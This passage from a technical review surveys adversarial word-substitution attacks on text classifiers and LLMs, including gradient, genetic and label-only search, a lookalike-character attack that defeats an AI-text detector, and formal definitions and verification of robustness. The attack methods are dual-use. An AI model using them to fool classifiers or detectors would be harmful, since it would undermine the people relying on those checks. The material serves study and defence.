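In the three-word example, "weary clumsy drama" and "tired awkward drama" could become parents, and a child would have a one in four chance of inheriting both changes, the combination that greedy search missed. But the method needs many queries. Testing four candidates for each of 60 texts over 20 generations takes 4,800 queries.

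### Using the gradient

A white-box attacker can estimate the effect of a replacement without running the network on it. *HotFlip* (2017) introduced this method for a classifier that reads single characters, and *OutFlip* (2021) sets out the version for words, with a minimum similarity and a part-of-speech filter. Both represent each word as a one-hot vector, which has one entry for every word in the vocabulary, a 1 for the word in the text and 0 for all others. Replacing *v* with *w* at position *t* lowers one entry by 1 and raises another by 1, so the estimated change in the classifier's error *L* is

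Δ*L* ≈ ∂*L*/∂*x*(*t*, *w*) − ∂*L*/∂*x*(*t*, *v*).

The attacker picks the replacement with the largest estimated increase in error. Testing every swap in a 100-word text with eight replacements per word would take 800 runs of the network. *White-to-Black* (2019) explains that HotFlip instead needs one forward run to compute the error and one backward run to compute all the gradients. HotFlip then uses beam search to combine several changes.

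The estimate is a linear extrapolation from the original text, so it is reliable only for small steps, and Lei and colleagues point out that the vectors of synonyms can be far apart. The linear estimate also makes the optimisation problem easy because it ignores interactions between words. Each replacement gets a fixed value regardless of the others, so the best *R* changes are the *R* with the largest values. In the three-word example, the gradient for "tired" and "clumsy" is exactly zero, because a small change in the first window doesn't affect the maximum. The two replacements therefore look useless, even though they work together.

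Lei and colleagues' attack uses the gradient only to choose which words to try replacing. It takes the five words with the largest gradients, tries combinations of their replacements on the actual network, and repeats. They compared this with pure greedy and pure gradient search on a convolutional network, using the same replacement lists and allowing each method to change up to 20% of the words.

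| Texts | Gradient alone | Greedy | Gradient, then combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, real or fake | 12.8% | 28.4% | 45.4% |
| Emails, spam or not | 3.4% | 24.9% | 45.3% |
| Yelp reviews | 9.1% | 45.0% | 55.9% |

The combined attack also took about a quarter as long as greedy search. Part of its advantage may be specific to this network, which randomly switched off 5% of its units even while classifying. Lei and colleagues suggest that this noise hid the small gain from changing a single word, but not the larger effect of changing five at once.

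### Searching between the words

Gradients can also guide a search that temporarily leaves the set of real texts. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021) introduced GBDA, an attack that searches for a probability distribution over texts instead of a single text. It keeps a table Θ with a row for each position in the text and a column for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns each row into probabilities, such as 60% "found" and 40% "discovered".

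Drawing a word from these probabilities is a discrete step with no useful gradient, so GBDA replaces it with a smooth approximation, the Gumbel-softmax. This adds random noise to each entry of the row, divides by a temperature *T* and applies the softmax again. The result is a mixture of words, and the network receives the corresponding mixture of their vectors. As *T* approaches zero, each mixture approaches a single word.

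Gradient descent then adjusts Θ to minimise three terms, which *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) writes out as

expected attack loss + λ₁ × (how improbable a language model finds the text) + λ₂ × (a penalty for departing from the original meaning).

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much fluency and similarity count. At the end, the attacker draws real texts from the distribution and checks whether they fool the classifier. The attacker can also use the same texts against other models.

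Some of the progress can be lost at this last step. Suppose "found" lies at 0 on a line and "discovered" at 1, and the wrong label's score at a point *p* between them is 4*p*(1 − *p*). The score reaches its maximum of 1 at the midpoint and is 0 at both words. A search that ends at the midpoint has found a weakness that no real text can trigger. A low temperature reduces this risk by keeping the mixtures close to real words, but it also makes the function less smooth and the gradients less useful. GBDA also replaces the fixed lists with a penalty for dissimilarity. A large enough gain can outweigh that penalty, so a text the attack finds may lie outside the perturbation set that Jia and colleagues define.

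### Starting from a wrong answer

An attacker who sees only the predicted label can't tell whether a substitution helped until the label changes, so label-only attacks work backwards from a text that is already misclassified. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* picks 30% of the positions at random and swaps in random synonyms until the classifier gives a wrong answer. It then restores original words for as long as the answer stays wrong, starting with those that most increase similarity to the original text. Finally, it improves the result with a genetic algorithm.

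LBA, by Guo and colleagues, uses the same kind of start but refines the text by random sampling. At each step it proposes a new synonym for one of the words already changed. It accepts the proposal partly by chance, and the probability is higher for texts that are fluent and similar to the original and for positions where earlier changes produced wrong answers. Unlike greedy search, it can return to any of these positions later and revise an early choice.

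### Success rates from LSTMs to BERT

In 2018, Alzantot and colleagues tested their genetic attack on an LSTM (a type of recurrent network) that labelled 90% of IMDB reviews correctly. On reviews cut to 100 words, the attack fooled the network 97% of the time and changed 14.7% of the words on average. Repeating the same replacement step without a population of texts to combine worked only 52% of the time and changed 19% of the words. Combining texts helped, although the genetic attack also had many more tries.

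BERT was more accurate than earlier classifiers but hardly more robust to these attacks. TextFooler fooled it on 85% to 95% of texts across five datasets, before other researchers tightened the filters on allowed substitutions. Guo and colleagues found that the success rate also depends on how many queries the attacker can make.

| Texts | Query limit | TextFooler on BERT | Label-only attacks on BERT |
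|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 50 | 13.7% | 90.7% |
| Short film reviews | 150 | 73.2% | 94.6% |
| IMDB | 400 | 40.3% | 87.3% |
| IMDB | 1,000 | 75.0% | 93.3% |

The label-only attacks share one success rate because they share their starting step. They beat TextFooler, even though it has access to the probabilities, because TextFooler uses its first queries to rank words, while random replacement can succeed almost immediately. However, the label-only attacks alter the text more. With 50 queries on short reviews, LBA changed 14% of the words and the other four label-only attacks changed between 22% and 31%. Volunteers gave the original label to at most 70% of short reviews altered this way, so a fair number of these successes are probably not mistakes by BERT.

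GAversary, an evolutionary attack that Singh and colleagues published in 2026, goes further in this direction. It can change any word except common function words, and replacements don't have to match the original's part of speech or meet a similarity threshold. It hides a word, looks for replacements whose vectors fit the surrounding context, and keeps the one that does the most damage to the prediction. The table gives accuracy over the whole test set.

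| Classifier and texts | Before attack | After BAE | After GAversary | Words changed by GAversary | Queries by GAversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, short film reviews | 76.8% | 27.6% | 5.8% | 21% | 92 |
| LSTM, short film reviews | 77.9% | 25.0% | 7.0% | 20% | 89 |
| BERT, short film reviews | 84.2% | 36.5% | 19.5% | 21% | 133 |
| CNN, AG News | 91.6% | 73.9% | 56.9% | 13% | 204 |
| LSTM, AG News | 91.6% | 73.5% | 62.1% | 13% | 205 |
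| BERT, AG News | 95.1% | 81.6% | 73.2% | 12% | 218 |

BAE changed roughly half as many words, so the comparison doesn't measure search quality alone. Some of GAversary's replacements are fine, such as "ultimate" for "final", but others fit less well, such as "whopping" for "dramatic". News topics were much harder to disguise than opinions, presumably because a sports report contains many words related to sport.

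*Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models* (Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad, 2026) reports that manipulating Arabic conjunctions, which one would not expect to carry sentiment, reduced the accuracy of BERT-type sentiment classifiers by up to 58%.

Some classifiers resist greedy word swaps. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) reports such an attack on a detector of AI-written text, using BERT to propose replacements. On 49 of 50 texts, no single substitution lowered the detector's score enough to be worth making. The paper concludes that the signal is spread across the whole text rather than concentrated in a few words. That is plausible, but a search that stops when no single swap helps would also miss a combination like "weary awkward". The same detector failed on 41% of texts when the attacker replaced letters with lookalike characters.

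### Large language models as classifiers

Sultana and colleagues explain that a large language model used as a classifier answers in words, which a program then maps to a label. Two recent studies used word substitution to attack both these models and older ones. Belde and colleagues used the greedy method above with the model's probabilities and WordNet synonyms, and did not limit the number of changes. Guo and colleagues used LBA, which uses only the model's labels and requires synonyms to match the original word's part of speech.

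| Model | Texts | Attack | Queries | Words changed | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | IMDB | Greedy | 430 | 7% | 98% |
| Llama 3 | AG News | Greedy | 155 | 28% | 67% |
| Llama 2 7B | Short film reviews | LBA | 50 | 15% | 90% |
| Llama 2 7B | Yelp | LBA | 200 | 13% | 63% |
| Vicuna 7B | Short film reviews | LBA | 50 | 11% | 97% |
| Vicuna 7B | Yelp | LBA | 200 | 10% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | Short film reviews | LBA | 50 | 20% | 72% |
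| GPT-4o | Yelp | LBA | 200 | 22% | 51% |

The query figures for the greedy attack are averages over successful attacks, while those for LBA are upper limits. The attacker of Llama 3 had more information, more queries and looser rules than the attacker of Llama 2, so the 98% success rate doesn't mean Llama 3 is weaker. Under LBA, where the rules were the same for every model, the attack succeeded less often against GPT-4o than against the two small models and had to change more words. It is not certain that this model was GPT-4o, because Guo and colleagues use that label but list the version as GPT-4o-mini-tts, the name of a text-to-speech model.

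These rates also include texts whose original label may no longer be correct. Belde and colleagues had nobody check their altered texts, and a news report with 28% of its words replaced from a thesaurus may no longer have a clear topic. LBA made Llama 2 classify a favourable restaurant review as negative by changing "top notch" to "top buttocks" and "prompt" to "expeditious". A human reader would find the wording puzzling but would still see that the customer was happy, so this example does count as a mistake by the model.

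There seem to be no published word-substitution results for the leading models of 2026. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Singh and colleagues tested no large language models in their 2026 paper. Newer models may well do better on "top buttocks".

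## What exactly do continuous and discrete robustness require?

A failed attack may have missed a harmful combination of words. Robustness is a claim about every permitted text, so its definition has to specify which texts are permitted and what the classifier must do on them. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska give one definition for vectors and one for words.

### The two definitions

Take a text of *l* words and join its word vectors into one long list *x* of *l* × *d* numbers. The classifier *f* turns such a list into a label. Local continuous robustness at *x* requires that

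*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*′ in Ball(*x*, ε), where Ball(*x*, ε) = {*x*′ : ‖*x* − *x*′‖ₚ ≤ ε}.

The symbol ‖·‖ₚ stands for the norm the researcher has chosen, usually L2 or L∞. Continuous robustness requires the classifier to give the same label to every list of numbers within distance ε of the embedded text.

Local discrete robustness makes the same demand, but only for those members of the ball that spell out a text:

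*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*′ in D-Ball(*x*, ε), where D-Ball(*x*, ε) = Ball(*x*, ε) ∩ 𝓔(𝒱)ˡ.

Here 𝓔(𝒱) is the set of vectors for words in the vocabulary, 𝓔(𝒱)ˡ is the set of all sequences of *l* such vectors, and ∩ denotes the elements that the two sets share. A vocabulary of 50,000 words yields about 10⁴⁷⁰ sequences of 100 words, which is a finite number, whereas the ε-ball has infinitely many members whenever ε is above zero.

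Neither definition involves meaning, grammar or the correct label. Both keep the number of vectors fixed, so they cover swaps of one word for another but not paraphrases of a different length.

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska state in Proposition 1 that continuous robustness implies discrete robustness, but that the converse is generally false. The argument for the first claim has three steps.

1. Suppose that *f* is continuously robust at *x* for some ε, and pick any *x*′ in the discrete ball.
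2. The discrete ball is the intersection of the ε-ball with another set, so *x*′ also lies in the ε-ball.
3. Continuous robustness then gives *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*). Since *x*′ could have been any member of the discrete ball, *f* is discretely robust.

For the second half, La Malfa and Kwiatkowska point out that the ε-ball is not contained in the discrete ball. Strictly speaking, that is not enough. A classifier that gives every input the same label satisfies both definitions, however much larger one set is than the other. To refute the converse, one needs a classifier that changes its answer somewhere in the ball but not at any real text. (At ε = 0 no such classifier exists, because both sets contain only *x*.)

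### A pocket where no word lies

Four words in a two-dimensional space are enough for a counterexample. The text is the single word "good", at (0, 0). The vocabulary also has "nice" at (0.3, 0), "great" at (0, 0.4) and "bad" at (0.9, 0).

The model answers "negative" wherever the first number exceeds 0.8, which is sensible, since the only word there is "bad". It also answers "negative" inside a small pocket, a disc of radius 0.05 around (0.25, 0.25), where no word lies. Everywhere else it answers "positive". Under the L2 norm, the two definitions give these results:

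| ε | Words in the discrete ball | Discrete robustness | Continuous robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | good | holds | holds |
| 0.3 | good, nice | holds | holds |
| 0.4 | good, nice, great | holds | fails |
| 1 | good, nice, great, bad | fails | fails |

The row for ε = 0.4 is the counterexample because the model classifies all three words as positive, but the ball now includes most of the pocket.

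*Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* (La Malfa, Wu and colleagues, 2020) defines the maximal safe radius as the largest ε for which the prediction stays the same throughout the ball. The centre of the pocket is √(0.25² + 0.25²) ≈ 0.354 from "good", and its edge is 0.05 closer, so the maximal safe radius is about 0.30. A proof of continuous robustness can therefore cover "nice", which is just inside that radius, but not "great", even though the model classifies "great" correctly.

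An attacker who tried only real words would find a loose upper bound on this radius. The nearest word that changes the answer is "bad", at a distance of 0.9, so the attacker would learn only that the safe radius is below 0.9, which is three times its true value.

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska describe much the same situation, in which a region of safe replacements cannot grow because it would then include a patch of harmful vectors. One could in principle verify a region that bends around the patch, but they note that such shapes take a lot of computation and that nobody uses them in practice. They conclude that continuous robustness is in general an ill-posed property for language.

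Whether the pocket matters depends on what the attacker can do. An attacker who can only type words can never reach it, so a failure of continuous robustness is not evidence that a word-substitution attack exists. A proof of continuous robustness is still useful because it rules out an attack with any real text in the ball, without anyone having to list those texts. Calling continuous robustness "ill-posed" therefore seems too strong, since it is sufficient but not necessary for discrete robustness.

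The row for ε = 1 shows a different problem. The ball now includes "bad", and discrete robustness fails because the model correctly classifies it as negative. To pass, a model would have to classify "bad" as positive. This problem affects both definitions, because restricting the ball to real words excludes the pocket but still leaves antonyms in.

### Three sets of real texts

Papers on word substitution use at least three different sets of real texts, and a model can be robust on one and fail on another.

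- The discrete ball contains the texts whose vectors lie within ε of the original. It depends on the classifier's own embedding and on the norm.
- The product of substitution sets, which Jia and colleagues use, does not depend on distance once the lists are fixed.
- The budgeted set is the part of that product with at most *R* changed words. Huang and colleagues verify robustness on a set of this type.

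*Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) defines both the full product and the budgeted set, and calls the largest budget that a model withstands the model's maximum robustness radius. This radius is a number of words, while the maximal safe radius of La Malfa and colleagues is a distance in the embedding space, so the two cannot be compared despite their similar names.

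To see how the sets differ, suppose the attacker can change only the two uses of "good" in the review "good cast, good script". Each can stay or become "nice" or "great", with the same word vectors as before. The product set contains 3 × 3 = 9 texts. With a budget of one changed word, 5 remain: the original, two with the first "good" changed, and two with the second changed.

Which texts the discrete ball contains depends on ε. Changing both words to "nice" moves the text by √(0.3² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.42 under the L2 norm, so at ε = 0.4 the ball contains no text with both words changed and happens to match the budgeted set. Changing both to "great" moves the text by 0.57. At ε = 0.9 the ball therefore contains all 9 permitted texts, but also 2 texts with one "good" changed to "bad", which the lists do not allow.

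A continuous guarantee carries over to the product only if the ball reaches every permitted text. Let *r*ᵢ be the distance from word *i* to its farthest permitted replacement, measured in the embedding that the classifier uses. The farthest text in the product replaces every word with its farthest option, so the ball contains the whole product exactly when

- max(*r*₁, …, *r*ₗ) ≤ ε under the L∞ norm, and
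- √(*r*₁² + … + *r*ₗ²) ≤ ε under the L2 norm.

Under L2 with a budget of *R* words, the sum includes only the *R* largest distances. If the condition fails, the guarantee still covers the permitted texts inside the ball, but not those outside it.

The condition can fail even for excellent synonyms. Jia and colleagues choose replacements in a counter-fitted space but classify with different vectors, so a word's nearest neighbour in the counter-fitted space may be far away in the classifier's space. They therefore build a region around the vectors of the permitted words instead of choosing an ε first, which might be too small to include them.

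### One allowance for each word, or one for the whole text

Under the L∞ norm, each word may move by up to ε regardless of how far the others have moved, just as a product of substitution sets allows each word to be replaced independently of the others.

An L2 bound of ε limits the sum of the squared changes across all words to ε². At ε = 0.8, an attacker could change one word by 0.8, four words by 0.4 each, or seven words by 0.3 each. Because the changes are squared, doubling the change to a word uses four times as much of the limit.

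Because all words share one allowance, an L2 ball large enough to cover every synonym in a long text can also admit words with a different meaning. Suppose that a review has 100 replaceable words and that each word's farthest synonym is at distance 0.4. The L2 ball needs a radius of √(100 × 0.4²) = 4 to contain the text with all 100 words replaced by these synonyms. If the words were all "good", which is 0.9 from "bad", this ball would also contain texts with 19 of them changed to "bad", because 19 × 0.9² is about 15.4, which is less than 4² = 16. An L∞ ball with ε = 0.4 contains the same 100 synonyms and excludes "bad", provided that 0.4 and 0.9 are also the L∞ distances, as they are in the four-word example.

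The L∞ ball has the opposite weakness when there is a budget. Each number varies independently, so a ball that allows any one word to change by a given amount also allows all of them to change by that amount at once. Huang and colleagues, who want to verify robustness to a few substitutions, make the same objection to box-shaped regions. A box that contains every text within the budget also contains texts in which every word has changed, and the model may fail on one of these even if it doesn't fail on any text within the budget.

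The norm also changes which vectors are near a single word. In the four-word example, the L∞ ball around "good" is a square with a corner pointing straight at the pocket. With the same model and words, the maximal safe radius falls from 0.30 to about 0.215, where that corner touches the pocket, and a continuous proof no longer covers even "nice".

The requirement depends on both the norm and what it is applied to, which varies between papers. La Malfa and colleagues join the vectors of all the words under attack into one vector and take its norm. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) places a separate ball of radius ε around each word under attack, so each word has its own allowance even under L2. With *t* words under attack, the region formed by these balls contains the joint ball of radius ε and fits inside the joint ball of radius ε√*t*. For four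 words, a guarantee of 0.4 per word is thus at least as strong as a joint guarantee of 0.4 and at most as strong as a joint guarantee of 0.8.

A safe radius also has to be judged against the size of the whole space. La Malfa and colleagues rescale their embeddings so that every number lies between 0 and 1, so no two texts are more than 1 apart under L∞. Under L2, two vectors of 50 such numbers can be up to √50 ≈ 7.1 apart. A radius of 1 therefore covers the whole space under L∞ but rather little of it under L2. For this reason, they also divide the safe radius by the largest possible distance. If the result exceeds 1, no replacement of the chosen words, synonym or not, can change the prediction.

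### A ball with only one text in it

In the first row of the earlier table, where ε = 0.2, the model is discretely robust because the ball contains no word except "good", so there is no substitution that could change the label. Whenever ε is smaller than the distance from each word to its nearest neighbour, every model is discretely robust, however fragile.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that a transformer's final answers and certain of its internal patterns stay stable under small changes to the embedded text. For BERT-tiny, a very small BERT model, they use L∞ balls with ε between 0.001 and 0.002. They also measured the distance from each of the model's 30,522 tokens to its nearest neighbour. The smallest of these distances is 0.030 and the median is 0.106.

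So even the larger ball extends only 7% of the way to the nearest possible swap. At that radius, Zhang and colleagues certify the predictions on 95 of 100 film-review sentences. These results are about vectors, and none of the balls contains a second text. Zhang and colleagues have in mind attackers who can alter the vectors directly, which they describe as the standard model in earlier work on verifying transformers, and they say explicitly that they are not targeting word substitutions. A reader who sees "certified robustness" and "sentiment analysis" in the same abstract could easily miss the distinction.

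*Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) shifts the word embeddings of a text and then looks up the token nearest to each shifted vector by cosine similarity. The shifts were measurable on every task, but the lookup always returned the original token.

This kind of lookup can return a different word even when the ball contains no other word. Under an ordinary distance, a vector stays closest to its own word if it moves less than half the distance to the nearest other word, but it may end up closer to another word if it moves further. The perturbation can be harmful even if the ball contains no other word or the lookup still returns the original one, because the network computes with the shifted vector and not with the token that the lookup returns.

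### The same answer or the right answer

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska compare the new prediction with the old one, not with the correct label. A classifier that labels every text "positive" is therefore robust at every text, for every ε. A classifier that gives a review and all its neighbours the same wrong label is also robust at that review.

Jia and colleagues, Huang and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues require the correct label *y* instead:

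*f*(*x*′) = *y* for every *x*′ in the perturbation set.

The perturbation set includes the original text, so this requires the classifier to label the original correctly and to make the same prediction for every text in the set. The two definitions agree on original texts that the classifier labels correctly. Shi and colleagues consider only such texts, so the choice of definition makes no difference in their work.

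The choice of definition can make a difference over a whole test set. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 reviews correctly. For 70 of the 100, its prediction is constant across the review's perturbation set, but 6 of those 70 predictions are wrong. Then 70% of the reviews satisfy the first definition, but robust accuracy is only 64%. Unlike robust accuracy, the first figure can exceed clean accuracy.

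Both definitions use the original text's label as the correct answer for every new text, so in the four-word example at ε = 1, they count the answer "negative" for "bad" as a failure. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska's alternative, semantic robustness, judges each new text by its own label, so it would count that answer as a success.

### From vectors to tokens

Recent work on large language models often defines robustness using distances between token sequences, without embeddings. In the doctoral thesis *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026) defines the neighbourhood of a text as all texts within distance ε of it and offers three ways to measure that distance.

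- Hamming distance is the number of changed positions, as in a substitution budget. Typical values of ε are 1 to 5 tokens.
- Levenshtein distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other. Typical values are 1 to 10.
- Semantic distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity of two sentence vectors. Typical values are 0.05 to 0.2.

Replacing one word can change several tokens. If a tokenizer keeps "prompt" whole but cuts "expeditious" into three pieces, replacing "prompt" with "expeditious" takes one substitution and two insertions. The Levenshtein distance is then 3, and the Hamming distance is undefined because the sequences have different lengths. Semantic distance avoids this problem, but Maloyan warns that it depends on the network that produces the sentence vectors. Chiang and Lee found that such a measure barely distinguished synonyms from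 antonyms.

*CluCERT* (2025), a method for certifying language models, defines its guarantee by Hamming distance, so the prediction must stay the same for every sentence that differs from the input in at most *d* tokens. Unlike the budgeted set of Yang and colleagues, this definition has no substitution lists, so as written it allows "good" to be replaced with "bad". A large certified radius is therefore desirable only for texts whose correct label does not depend on a few tokens.

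Checking robustness is also much harder without the lists. Yang and colleagues prove that, for any fixed budget, trying every allowed text verifies robustness in polynomial time. With the lists, the earlier twenty-word sentence has 76,081 such texts for a budget of three. If any of BERT-tiny's 30,522 tokens may appear at any position, a 20-token text has about 177 billion versions with exactly two changes. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) calls full certification over tokens intractable and uses a rough analysis of the embedding space instead. The resulting radius covers some token swaps, but others move the vectors further.

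*Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) also defines its neighbourhood by edit distance between token sequences, but studies attacks that change only how the text is split into tokens. Its definition of robustness sets an upper limit γ on the model's risk within the neighbourhood, and does not require the prediction to stay constant either. A smaller γ means a stronger guarantee.

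### From one text to a whole model

All the definitions so far are local, since each concerns one text and its neighbours. A model cannot be continuously robust at every point of the embedding space unless it always gives the same answer. A straight line from a positive review to a negative one can be divided into steps shorter than ε. If the model were robust at every point, no step could change its prediction, and both reviews would get the same label. A model that labels them differently must therefore fail to be robust somewhere on the line, though possibly only at points that are not texts. Real words can form such a path too. Jia and colleagues found a chain of neighbours between "good" and "bad".

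A global measure therefore usually averages over the texts that a model is likely to meet. La Malfa and colleagues suggest averaging the maximal safe radius over a set of inputs. Maloyan defines *R*_class as the expected share of inputs for which the decision stays the same throughout the neighbourhood, and relates it to the rate *V* at which attacks cause an undesirable output:

*V* ≤ β + (1 − *R*_class),

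where β is the rate of undesirable outputs without any attack. The proof divides the inputs into two groups. Inputs that already lead to an undesirable output contribute at most β. For any other input, an attack succeeds only if it changes the decision. The changed text lies in the neighbourhood by assumption, so the decision was not constant there, and such inputs make up at most 1 − *R*_class of the total.

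For the 100 reviews from before, β is 0.10 and *R*_class is 0.70, so the bound on the error rate under attack is 40%. The actual worst case is 36%, because 4 reviews are both wrong from the start and unstable, and the bound counts them twice. β is needed because *R*_class measures whether the answer stays the same, not whether it is right. The bound also covers only attacks that stay within the neighbourhood, which excludes most prompt injections, where the attacker adds instructions to the text.

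Yang and colleagues instead average over the neighbours of a single text. Their measure, PR, is the share of texts in the budgeted set that the classifier labels correctly, so PR = 1 is robustness in the strict sense. They estimate PR by drawing texts from the set at random. About 1,060 draws are enough to estimate it within 0.05 with 99% confidence, however large the set is.

The two ways of assessing a neighbourhood can suggest opposite conclusions. On IMDB reviews, Yang and colleagues fooled BERT more than 89.7% of the time by changing 4.5 words on average. Yet for more than 90% of the neighbourhoods, BERT withstood random substitutions with a probability above 0.9. Harmful combinations of substitutions exist around nearly every review, but they are rare. A high PR therefore suggests that a classifier tolerates accidental variation in wording, but it is weak evidence that the classifier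 resists an attacker who searches for the harmful combinations.

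## How much does a ball in embedding space say about real sentences?

The practical value of a proof over an ε-ball depends on how large a ball we can prove safe and which real texts it contains.

### Bounding the safe radius from both sides

La Malfa and colleagues set out to measure the maximal safe radius of ordinary convolutional networks and LSTMs. Computing this radius exactly is NP-hard, so they computed lower and upper bounds.

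The lower bound comes from a proof. A network's activation functions are nonlinear, which makes it hard to work out what the network does to a whole region. Linear relaxation encloses each function between two straight lines, one never below it and one never above. A program then carries these lines through the network layer by layer to calculate limits on the scores that the region could produce. If those limits guarantee that the original label scores highest throughout the ball, the ball is safe, and the largest ε that passes this test is the lower bound. The true radius may be larger, because the calculated limits can be wider than the actual range of scores.

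The upper bound comes from an attack that uses Monte Carlo tree search to substitute real words. Each level of the tree replaces one more word, and the search concentrates on branches where the network's confidence has dropped most. It picks substitutes from up to 10,000 nearest neighbours per word, with a part-of-speech filter. If a text found this way changes the label, the safe radius can't exceed that text's distance from the original.

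The table gives averages for changes to a single word, as fractions of the embedding's diameter. The diameter is the largest distance between any two word vectors. SST is a collection of short film reviews. GloVe is a general-purpose embedding trained on large bodies of text, while the Keras embedding is trained on the classification task itself. Both use 50 numbers per word here.

| Texts and embedding | Lower bound | Upper bound | Words with a successful replacement |
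|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, Keras | 0.055 | 0.986 | 1.4% |
| IMDB, GloVe | 0.018 | 0.951 | 5.1% |
| AG News, GloVe | 0.005 | 0.898 | 10.8% |
| SST, GloVe | 0.007 | 0.646 | 37.4% |

On SST, the average upper bound is about 90 times the lower one, mostly because of how La Malfa and colleagues recorded failed searches. When the search found no successful replacement for a word, they entered the full diameter, 1, as a default upper bound. This applies to 62.6% of the SST words, which contribute 0.626 to the average upper bound of 0.646. The other 37.4% contribute the remaining 0.020, so their successful replacements lay at an average distance of about 0.020 / 0.374 ≈ 0.05. The other GloVe rows give similar values. For words that the attack could exploit, the two bounds therefore differ by a factor closer to seven.

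The provable radius shrinks quickly as the embedding grows. With Keras embeddings on SST, the average lower bound for a convolutional network was 0.278 of the diameter at 5 numbers per word, 0.141 at 10, 0.023 at 25, 0.004 at 50 and 0.002 at 100. Part of this fall comes from dividing by the diameter, which is √*d* for *d* numbers per word and grows from 2.2 to 10. Without the division, the bound still falls from 0.623 to 0.023, a factor of 27. La Malfa and colleagues suggest that more dimensions give an attacker more directions in which to perturb the input. Their tree search showed the same trend, so loose bounds probably don't explain the whole fall. However, the SST classifiers with smaller embeddings were less accurate, with accuracy rising from 75% at 5 numbers per word to 82% at 100.

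Allowing more words to change also shrinks the radius. On AG News with 50-dimensional GloVe vectors, the lower bound (not divided by the diameter) was 0.040 for one word, 0.020 for two and 0.013 for three. Counter-fitting the vectors roughly doubled the single-word bound for a 5-dimensional Keras embedding, from 0.072 to 0.145, but raised it only from 0.011 to 0.015 for a 100-dimensional one.

La Malfa and colleagues found that, with small Keras embeddings, the lower bound for a word in some IMDB reviews exceeded the diameter of the embedding space, so no replacement for that word can change the label. This is plausible for long reviews, where one word among a hundred seldom determines the label.

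The upper bounds are harder to interpret. In one positive IMDB review, replacing "many" with "worst" changed the network's prediction to negative. This gives a valid upper bound, because the safe radius depends only on whether the prediction changes, but a reader might well agree with the new prediction. Replacing "China" with "U.S." moved a technology report into world news, which looks like a real mistake. The average upper bound includes both kinds of case. La Malfa and colleagues warn that in GloVe, especially with long vectors, the distance between two words is a poor guide to how much a swap matters.

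### The embedding gap

Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, call this kind of mismatch the embedding gap. In the narrow sense, it means that although an embedding turns every sentence into a vector, most vectors correspond to no sentence, so a person can't look at a region and see what it contains. They also use the term when an embedding places sentences with different meanings close together.

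They studied it on two tasks in which missing a sentence could do harm. One classifier must recognise questions like "Are you a robot?", so that a chatbot can disclose what it is, and the other must recognise medical queries. A separate network, Sentence-BERT, turns the whole sentence into one vector, which the classifier receives as 30 numbers. A region in this space can therefore contain sentences of any length, unlike a ball around a sequence of word vectors.

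Casadio and colleagues compared two ways of drawing a region around a sentence. The geometric region is an ε-ball in the L∞ norm, which is a cube. For the language-based region, a program rewords the sentence several times, for example by adding typos, dropping a word or changing the tense. It then rotates the axes to follow the spread of the resulting vectors and draws the smallest box around them. For the medical queries, a language model called Polyjuice supplied rewritten sentences.

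They judged the regions by three measures.

- Verifiability is the share of regions in which a program can prove that the classifier always gives the intended label.
- Generalisability is the share of a set of newly reworded sentences whose vectors fall inside at least one region.
- Embedding error is the share of regions that contain at least one sentence from the wrong class.

The next table gives the first two for classifiers without any robust training. ERAN and Marabou are verification programs, and ERAN uses cruder approximations than Marabou.

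| Task | Region | Proved by ERAN | Proved by Marabou | Reworded sentences inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot questions | Cube, ε = 0.005 | 88.67% | not given | 1.95% |
| Robot questions | Cube, ε = 0.05 | 0.00% | 1.79% | 38.47% |
| Robot questions | Box around word-level rewordings | 1.80% | 11.69% | 47.67% |
| Medical queries | Cube, ε = 0.005 | 97.86% | not given | 0.09% |
| Medical queries | Cube, ε = 0.05 | 5.00% | 37.96% | 28.49% |
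| Medical queries | Box around Polyjuice rewordings | 50.09% | 61.57% | 28.74% |

ERAN proved nearly 98% of the small cubes safe for the medical queries, but all 989 cubes together contained only 10 of 11,209 reworded sentences, so reporting only verifiability would overstate how useful the cubes are. In 30 dimensions, a cube ten times as wide has 10³⁰ times the volume. It contains many more reworded sentences but is much harder to verify.

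Boxes built from rewordings contain more of the test sentences than the wide cubes do, and more of them can be verified. For the medical queries, the gain in sentences is very small, but Marabou verifies 62% of the boxes compared with 38% of the cubes, even though the boxes' average volume is 200 times larger. Shape evidently matters as well as size. The comparison somewhat favours the boxes, because the same kinds of program produced both the boxes and the test sentences.

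The last column can also mislead, because it counts sentences in every region, including regions nobody proved safe. Of the reworded robot questions, 48% fall inside a box, but Marabou verified only 12% of the boxes. In a later experiment, Casadio and colleagues added rewordings from a chatbot and counted only sentences inside verified regions. The figure for the robot questions was 2.85%. It rose to 21.65% after they trained the classifier on worst-case points from the boxes and discarded rewordings whose vectors lay too far from the original. For the medical queries, it rose from 58.8% to 70.6%.

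In that experiment, embedding error affected at most 3 of the 3,400 regions (0.09%) for the robot questions and none for the medical ones. One region for questions about being a robot contained "You a chump", a garbled version of "Are you a chump?". But the measure counts only rewordings of sentences that started out in the wrong class. It excludes robot questions that the chatbot reworded into something else. For example, the chatbot turned a message asking whether the other party was human into "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?". Two people checked 50 of the chatbot's rewordings of the robot data and judged the label wrong in 20% and 24% of them. The true share of regions containing sentences from the wrong class is therefore probably well above 0.09%.

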